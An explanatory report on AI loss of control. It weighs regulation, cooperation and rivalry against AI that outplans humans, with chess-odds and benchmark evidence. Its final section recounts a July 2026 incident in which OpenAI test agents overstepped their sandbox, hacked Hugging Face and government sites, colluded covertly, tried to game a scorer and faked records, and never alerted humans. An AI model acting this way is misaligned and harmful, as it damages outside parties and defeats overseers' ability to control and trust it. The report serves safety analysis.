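# Whether Regulation, Company Cooperation or Many Rival Developers Can Prevent Loss of Control Once AI Plans Better Than Humans

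## The argument and the terms it uses

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This has not happened, but people worried about it before AI existed. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the worry to the writers Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to Alan Turing in 1951. In 1960, Norbert Wiener pointed out that it is difficult to give a machine the purpose people actually want, and in 1966, I. J. Good added that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly might escape human control.

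In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports the warning and notes that experts do not agree on how likely such a catastrophe is or how soon it might come.

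People who take the risk of losing control of AI seriously mostly look to three defences: government regulation, agreements between companies on limits, and many rival developers keeping one another's systems in check. Some writers argue that none of these can work once AI systems plan better than people do. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "control", "planning" and "work".

### Active and passive loss of control

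The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to prepare, uses the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency planning on the difference between these two cases. Responders can still act when recovery is extremely costly. If recovery is impossible, the outcome is permanent, though it need not be extinction, since people might survive with little say in how the world runs.

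The *International AI Safety Report* also separates active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring, hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In the passive kind, people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The report concentrates on the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts both under one definition.

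Active and passive loss of control can each happen quickly or slowly, although the literature usually describes active loss as a sudden takeover and passive loss as a slow handover among competing developers. For example, a system could weaken its overseers over years, and a government could hand a vital function to software in a week.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, control comes in degrees, and humans can lose it without any AI gaining it, for example through a severe enough disruption to the food supply. The argument about planning concerns active loss of control, so even a complete refutation of it would not address the passive kind, in which no AI gains control.

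### Outplanning, the threshold and misalignment

One agent outplans another when it reaches its goals despite the other's resistance by choosing better sequences of actions. Whether it can do this depends on the setting. For example, a chess program outplans every human at chess but cannot outplan anyone at anything else.

In this report, "the threshold" means the point at which AI systems reliably plan better than human institutions in the real world. Institutions are harder to outplan than individuals because a ministry or an army combines the planning of thousands of people and also has money and force. The threshold may well be a range, because the capabilities that would matter may not all arrive together. The *International AI Safety Report* lists these capabilities, which include AI systems carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight and copying themselves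 to new machines. Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough.

Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described something close to this threshold in a July 2026 podcast. Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Russell spoke of a "loss-of-control transition", after which a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are, and people "no longer have a say in what happens". Russell added that such transitions are not sharp.

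A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Ordinary training can produce such goals. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Sometimes the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

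### The argument in five steps

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the best-known case of this kind. The argument about safeguards reduces to the following premises.

1. AI systems come to outplan human institutions in the real world.
2. Some of those systems are misaligned.
3. People or other AI systems run every safeguard.
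4. A system that plans better than the operators of a safeguard anticipates it and finds a way round.
5. So the safeguards fail, and people lose control.

Premise 1 is an empirical forecast. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as loss of control would require. It also found that the length of task they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the limit would rise from one-hour tasks to thousand-hour tasks in just under six years. The report's judgement soon looked out of date. By August, Veiga writes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or got round their security. Still, task length is an imperfect guide to whether AI can outplan humans, because in most tasks nobody is trying to stop the agent.

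Premise 2 is also empirical, and it is modest because it requires only that some systems be misaligned. But the *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access to something important. The five steps leave out the third. A defender would say that a system past the threshold can gain whatever access it lacks by persuading or deceiving people. That may be true, but the defender would have to show it.

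Premise 3 has a gap because some safeguards need very little operation. For example, a model that nobody has trained cannot escape. The premise also covers both human and AI guards. The argument assumes that the AI being guarded plans better than people, but an AI guard might plan as well as the system it watches. The argument therefore needs a further claim that AI guards are weaker, misaligned themselves, or prone to collusion, which is cooperation between agents against the interests of those who rely on them to compete or to check one another.

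Most of the argument's problems are in premise 4. If "outplan" means winning against resistance, then a system that outplans institutions gets past their safeguards by definition, and the argument depends entirely on premise 1. If it means planning better in some sense that researchers could measure beforehand, premise 4 becomes an empirical claim about how often better planning wins when information is missing or the other side has more resources. Either definition is reasonable, but the argument fails if it uses the measurable sense to support premise 1 and the winning sense to support premise 4.

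Philosophers have raised a related doubt. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the standard presentations of the problem, informal or mathematical, support the claim that advanced systems would be catastrophically hard to switch off. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. One is how hard alignment is, which bears on premise 2. Another is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which bears on premises 1 and 4. The third is what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system, which none of the five steps covers.

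### Regulation, cooperation and rivalry under the argument

Regulation can oblige a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, to test its models, report dangers and pay a fine if it fails to. The fine gives the company a reason to be careful, but it restrains a misaligned system only if the company's caution lets it control that system. The regulator also relies on tests, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. He also did not think emergency powers would be simple to use. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that a capable system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals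 against each other. Ordinary people would then struggle to tell whether the AI, the companies or the government had caused the trouble.

Cooperation between companies becomes difficult well before the threshold, because each company fears that if it stops, another will carry on. Gardels describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. Yet Russell also says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop and would do so if everyone else agreed. If they mean it, the prospects for cooperation are better than in a true prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to stop needs a penalty behind it because each company gains by cheating even when everyone else complies. A company that would rather stop when the others stop mainly needs assurance that they will. Verification, meaning ways for one party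 to check that another keeps an agreement, can provide that assurance.

According to the argument, an agreement between companies fails for a different reason once AI plans better than humans. The system that now needs restraining is not a party to the agreement, and it plans better than the engineers and inspectors who enforce the terms.

Relying on many rival developers means relying on a multipolar world, in which several developers, states or AI systems hold comparable power and none dominates. Here the guards are other AI systems, so the simple version of premise 4 does not apply to them. If five systems each have an independent 50% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, and the chance that all five are is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Adding developers therefore increases the danger if one misaligned system is enough to defeat everybody's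 safeguards, but helps greatly if one aligned system is enough to protect people from the others. Much depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and on whether the risks of misalignment are in fact independent, which is doubtful for companies that train their models in similar ways. A rival that does keep a misaligned system in check may also be protecting its own position, with no particular benefit to humans.

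### Three things "no safeguard can work" might mean

The conclusion that no safeguard can work is ambiguous about time. It has three readings:

- *Too late*: no measure works if people adopt it after the threshold.
- *No safe crossing*: no measure works if it lets AI reach the threshold, however early people adopt it.
- *No stopping*: no measure can keep AI from reaching the threshold.

The five steps apply most directly to *too late*, since by then the better planner is already present and able to interfere with whatever people propose. A defender of *no safe crossing* must also make the much bigger claim that measures prepared in advance, including alignment, would fail. If developers learned to align their systems before the threshold, premise 2 would be false and the argument would fail. Russell leaves this possibility open, saying that if designers build safety in from the beginning,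 "maybe we could coexist indefinitely and even flourish".

The five steps do not support *no stopping*. Before the threshold, a safeguard has to restrain companies and states, which plan about as well as the governments and rivals facing them. Premise 1 is not yet true at that stage, so nothing follows from it. People may be unable to control AI after the threshold and still be able to stop before reaching it. Christiano gives the usual reason to doubt that anyone will stop, the attitude that "if I don't do this, someone else will". But that is a claim about human incentives, like those made about arms races and overfishing, and should be judged by the record of human agreements.

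So *too late* can be true while *no stopping* is false, and the physicist Aguirre (2024) holds almost exactly that combination. His *Close the Gates* argues in seven steps that superhuman general-purpose AI would improve itself and lead "almost inevitably" to intelligences nobody could control, but that humanity can still decide not to build it. His precedents are human cloning, the engineering of inheritable human genes and advanced biological weapons, which people could have pursued but either never developed or stopped advancing. His main tool is a hard cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. He estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre comes close to *no safe crossing* but does not quite commit to it, since he allows that humanity might one day choose, as a species, to go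 further slowly. *Superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group ControlAI, likewise holds that a prohibition can prevent the danger.

Anyone who accepts *too late* but rejects *no stopping* has a deadline to worry about. Russell describes an earlier transition that is much harder to see than the loss of control itself. It occurs when the time left before AI reaches the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to think this has already happened. The headline of Gardels's article makes the stronger claim that the loss-of-control transition itself is under way. Russell is not quoted as saying that, and he reports the view that the earlier transition has passed as other people's opinion.

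People can recover from missing that deadline if they can still slow AI development, but Christiano worries that they may not be able to. He describes AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and thinks "our brakes" may already be inadequate for that. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, by not training larger and smarter models, until they and governments have built the means to slow down later.

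### The two main objections

One objection to the scenario is that AI systems may never gain the abilities it requires, or may be far better aligned than it assumes. The other is that institutions will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the argument. Their book's title is a conditional, and like Aguirre they hold that people can still choose not to build such systems. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists Will MacAskill among the book's critics, along with Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the reply *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Warrier's (2026) interview *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* contains the case for institutions, which is that "a long set of decisions" has to come before anything happens in the real world. This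 fairly describes how power grids, banks and armies work today. It is reassuring as long as the people making those decisions are hard to deceive or recruit, but Christiano expects a capable system to try to influence those same people.

Neither Russell nor Christiano fits entirely on one side. Both fear loss of control and want institutions to act while they still can. Russell interprets the chief executives' talk of stopping as a signal to governments to step in, but he is less sure that governments will. One of those executives told him to expect no effective intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded that as the best case.

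## What better planning wins, in chess with missing pieces and in real work

Premise 4 is that the better planner gets past a safeguard even when the other side has more resources. Chess players can test a small version of this in odds games, where the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. Since chess programs outplan every human, an odds game between a program and a person shows how much extra material the person needs to make up the difference.

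### Matches without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program built around a neural network. Its developers run versions that play at odds on the website Lichess. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the results of two early matches in which Leela started without a knight. In March 2024 it lost to the grandmaster David Navara, with two wins, six losses and two draws. In December 2024 it beat Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, with six wins, one loss and seven draws. The handicap had hardly changed either, but Leela now had a network that its developers had trained for odds play. The matches were short, but they suggest that better planning alone can turn a clear loss into a clear win.

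Players who were stronger still then lost by wider margins. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost 14–2 to Leela at knight odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds programs, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Nakamura also lost at rook odds. On the same forum, Blass and Kaufman discuss a slower match that the human won (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In the largest test with slow games, 19 players competed for prize money at a Jerusalem club in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results.

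| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws, losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana, then world no. 2 | knight | 3 min + 2 sec a move | 8.5 points to 0.5 | 94% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 sec | 14 points to 2 | 88% |
| Joel Benjamin, former US champion | knight | 60 min + 30 sec | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 sec | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
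| Grandmasters in the world top 50 | rook | mostly 3 min + 2 sec | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | rook | 90 min + 30 sec | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
| Lichess players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess | queen | 1 min | 338, 50, 58 | 81% |

More time to think helps human players a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that moving from three-minute to ninety-minute games improves human play at rook odds by about 600 rating points. In the slower games, it estimates that a strong grandmaster would break even with Leela at knight odds, and an international master, one title lower, would break even at rook odds. Blass (2025) wrote in October that Leela would still lose to the very best humans in slow games at knight odds. So a person with extra material can hold off a much better planner if they have enough time, but usually not if they are in a hurry. This matters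 for safeguards because some give people weeks to decide and others only minutes.

Leela's style of play also helps it. It avoids even exchanges, since being behind by nine pieces to eight is better than being behind by five to four, and it keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97% on a Lichess measure that compares a player's moves with a strong program's. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler records that Navara went into his match with five rules for himself, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions simple and quiet. A side with more resources benefits from keeping things simple, because that gives the other side fewer chances to outplan it.

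People can also learn. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games would win $300. Several grandmasters failed. Jeffery Xiong had a losing record on his first day but finished ahead by 20 to 14.

When a player is missing enough pieces, planning stops helping. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however well they plan.

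### Turning a lead in skill into a chance of winning

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and E is 1/2. With a lead of 400 points, E = 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800, E = 1/(1 + 10⁻²) = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's score to the weaker player's by ten.

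The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 22 points out of 31, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(22/9), or about 155 rating points. Adding the opponents' average rating of 2166 gives 2321, so Leela without a rook played about as well as a human rated 2321 with all the pieces. This puts planning and resources on one scale. If a program is rated 800 points above its opponent and a handicap lowers its effective rating by 400, its expected score falls from 99% to 91%. In practice, the effect of a handicap varies with the time limit and the opponent.

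A spectator can use the formula without understanding chess. Predicting Leela's moves is much harder, and anyone who could do it reliably could play as well as Leela by making those moves. The winner is easier to predict because many different games end in the same result, and the stronger player can steer towards one of them whatever the opponent does. Yudkowsky has long used this point to argue that people can expect to lose to a superhuman AI without being able to say how.

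I think this is right as far as it goes, but the spectator's confidence comes from a long record of games under fixed rules.

Nobody has such a record for AI systems against governments. Guesswork is a poor substitute, since for decades most chess players would have said that a master with an extra rook could not lose a slow game to any program.

### How the world differs from a chessboard

Both chess players see the whole board, but an AI system working against a government would not know which of its messages people were reading or which backups existed offline. Its overseers would also lack information, especially about what the system intends, so secrecy does not clearly favour either side.

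Leela's developers could also practise easily. By December 2025 the odds programs had played over a million games, and the developers chose openings partly by how well they worked against humans. Nobody can rehearse the overthrow of a state a million times, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Simulations can replace some of the practice, but only as far as they resemble a real attempt.

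Chance further reduces the advantage of better planning. Suppose a coin toss decides 40% of contests and skill decides the rest. A planner with an 800-point lead then wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.99, or about 79% of the time instead of 99%. That is still a large advantage, but a cautious planner might not risk everything on it.

Physical limits also restrict what better planning can achieve. Cells take time to grow and chip factories take years to build, however good the plan is. An AI system would also need people or robots to do physical work for it, although it might be able to get people's help by paying or deceiving them.

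The biggest difference from chess may be that the players can change the rules. Navara could not unplug Leela in the middle of a game, but a government can cut power, freeze bank accounts or pass a law. An AI system could likewise earn money, copy itself and find allies before anyone knew there was a contest, so its handicap might be much smaller by the time the conflict became open. This is a reason to restrict its access and resources early, while people still have the advantage.

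### Is there a ceiling on forecasting and persuasion?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. They consider chess a misleading example because human limits matter unusually much there. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams using simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think much of the error in both activities is impossible to remove and skilled people are already close to the limit.

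Some arithmetic shows why that could be true of forecasting. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose the available evidence supports a 70% chance of some event. A perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while someone who says 60% gets 0.22. The difference is only 0.01 because most of the error comes from the uncertainty of the event, which both forecasters face.

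One reply is that small advantages add up. A planner with a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent, equal bets has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and a chance above 99.9% after 1,000. Traders make money this way. A small advantage helps much less in a gamble that the planner cannot repeat.

Another reply is that the ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI system that reads millions of documents, or gets into private ones, may have evidence that raises the 70% to 95%. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit applies to people and machines with roughly the same information, and an AI system might come to have more information than people do.

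The results of forecasting contests so far fit both views. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model. By October 2025 the gap was smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported Brier scores (lower is better) of about 0.08 for the superforecasters and 0.10 for the best model, and its trend line projected that the two would be equal around the end of 2026. Even then, the prediction would fail only if the models went on to do much better than the humans.

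The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea of a ceiling. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz for money while a chat partner tried to steer their answers. The partner was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid to succeed. The model persuaded people more often, including when it steered them towards wrong answers that cost them money. But a wrong quiz answer costs little, and participants had no colleagues to consult. Persuading an official to hand over a password is harder, and persuading a whole ministry is harder still.

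### Running shops and negotiating alliances

Running a business is a useful test of planning because early mistakes affect everything that comes later. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and price over many months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one human who tried. But every model had some runs that collapsed, for instance because the agent misread a delivery date and never resumed running the business.

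Real customers were harder to deal with. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a later Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model found suppliers, but staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes below cost, and the shop lost money. The customers were only playing around, but an opponent who meant harm would have found the same weakness.

AI became good at negotiation early, however, when the rules were fixed. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero entered an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private messages. Across 40 games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning program built for that game.

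Newer models have overtaken all of these systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. The model also scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer work. We can therefore infer little about current models from the old shop results, but those results do show why a profit in a simulation is weak evidence of how a model would do in a shop with real customers.

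### Research tasks that agents finish alone

The best recent figures on long tasks come from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

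Agents finish 35% of the longer tasks. If each longer task were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, they would finish about 21%. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different kinds of task, but it suggests that agents now recover from some of their mistakes, which is a large part of what planning requires.

The average combines very different results across activities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). People still did most of the planning. In OpenAI's September figures, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. More than half of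 the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Benchmark results are more impressive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, estimates that the newest models have a horizon of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about half the seven months given in the *International AI Safety Report*.

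Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty.

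Critics also doubt that the benchmark resembles real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on actual tasks at the research group Epoch AI, in which none met the group's standard for an employee.

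AI models seem weakest at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. That is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to show. The weakness may not last, because METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

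### How near the threshold is

AI systems have long planned better than humans in board games, and at fast chess they can do so even with a rook missing. They also match or beat the best humans at many tasks whose answers a computer can check. Computer security is the most worrying of these tasks because it involves real opponents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, according to The Next Web. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

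AI agents are less advanced at research. They carry out many parts of a plan, but people still choose most of the goals and rescue many of the attempts. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain. Premise 1 is mainly about running an organisation for months against people who are trying to stop it. Agents are even further from doing this, and no published test measures it directly.

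Current systems therefore seem far from able to outplan a government that is paying attention and has time to respond, though they may already be able to outplan a company's security team over a weekend. With success on some research tasks doubling in seven months, this gap could narrow quickly, and a measure that takes five years to negotiate might come too late.

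## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI agents broke into its servers during a test at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It calls the break-in the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Because the agents got past safeguards at two companies, the break-in is a real-world test of premise 4, that the better planner finds a way around safeguards.

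The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

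### How isolated agents came to work together

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

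Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment, but all of them could install software from the same internal store. On 8 July, one agent found it could leave messages there for the others. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

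The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They held the flags back because they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents could have had perfect scores just by submitting their flags. Instead, the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mostly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

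### What the agents planned and what they stumbled on

The agents quickly organised themselves without being told to. One agent with a large budget of computing time sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and the agents it recruited passed work on to others. Agents divided jobs into "lanes", reserved shared equipment and vetoed one another's riskier ideas. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began signing messages cryptographically.

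Some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them to run experiments that might end their run but would teach the others something. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated before concluding "Sacrifice rational."

OpenAI's training had encouraged this behavior, though the company had not ordered it. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but it found in past training records that agents had sometimes improvised their own channels and that training had reinforced the habit.

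The attack on Hugging Face was much less deliberate. An agent noticed a restricted dataset there that might be useful and asked whether anyone had a login. Another agent found working credentials that users had exposed publicly. The next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, and hundreds of agents stopped their own work to join in. They had administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on one server.

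Many of the agents had no clear idea what they would gain. The agent that took the decisive step hoped to find old logs that might contain something new. The agent that had handed out many assignments thought Hugging Face might host the programs it was supposed to break into. It sent other agents to look, and they found no connection. It then seems to have lost interest.

The agents carried out individual steps skillfully but often planned poorly. They repeatedly mispredicted when their environments would reset. One allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal. Most importantly, they never discovered that their central assumption was false. The assumption was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, but they based several days of work on it.

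### Who noticed, and how long it took

The dates below come from OpenAI, *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* (Bacon, 2026), and *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026).

| What agents did | When | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in the software store | 12 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | 2 weeks |
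| Made themselves administrators of the store | 26 June | OpenAI, on 5 July, after the store crashed | 9 days |
| Set up a new message board | 8 July | OpenAI, by 20 July | 12 days |
| Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days at most |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | 9 days |
| Probed an Australian website | June | OpenAI, in August | 1 to 3 months |
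| Tried to hack a US Department of Education website | 17 June | Outside researchers, who told the department on 25 September | 100 days until the department heard |

OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken it over. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the hole and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The rebuilt store kept the agents off the internet for less than two days.

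Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI followed up a separate alert and found agents attacking its own infrastructure. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had used, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

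OpenAI took even longer to disclose its agents' activity on government websites. On 25 September, it disclosed that they had taken public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Bacon reports that the agents reached the Census data with login details they had found online. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not find that the agents had accessed non-public information at the Commission.

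The attempt on the Department of Education was cruder. Agents that apparently came from OpenAI sent its site more than 200,000 requests, one of which was a simple, unsuccessful hacking attempt. Cable and colleagues think the agents were trying to answer a test question about school counsellors and bullying. The department saw no effect on its services, which is reassuring about the damage but gives little reason to think anyone can detect such attempts.

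A more serious case may have happened in Australia, whose prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the national healthcare database.

### No lasting escape and no evident bid for power

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus, told CNN that the government-website incident was "another example of a loss of human control". It was not a loss of control in the stricter sense used here, because people regained control with modest effort and expense. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and stopped when OpenAI ended the tests. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe a model copying itself to an outside machine. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one agent mistook the error for a sign of an overloaded server and decided to wait.

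Some of the access outlasted the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators again.

The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is also no sign that they sought power for its own sake. Still, 66 of the 100 agents in the sample showed a general interest in getting hold of credentials or shared infrastructure. Because these are useful for almost any goal, an agent can gain a good deal of power while pursuing something else.

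The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

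They also worked hard at faking their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of which were small tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to deceive the imaginary scorer and showed very little interest in deceiving people. But the investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

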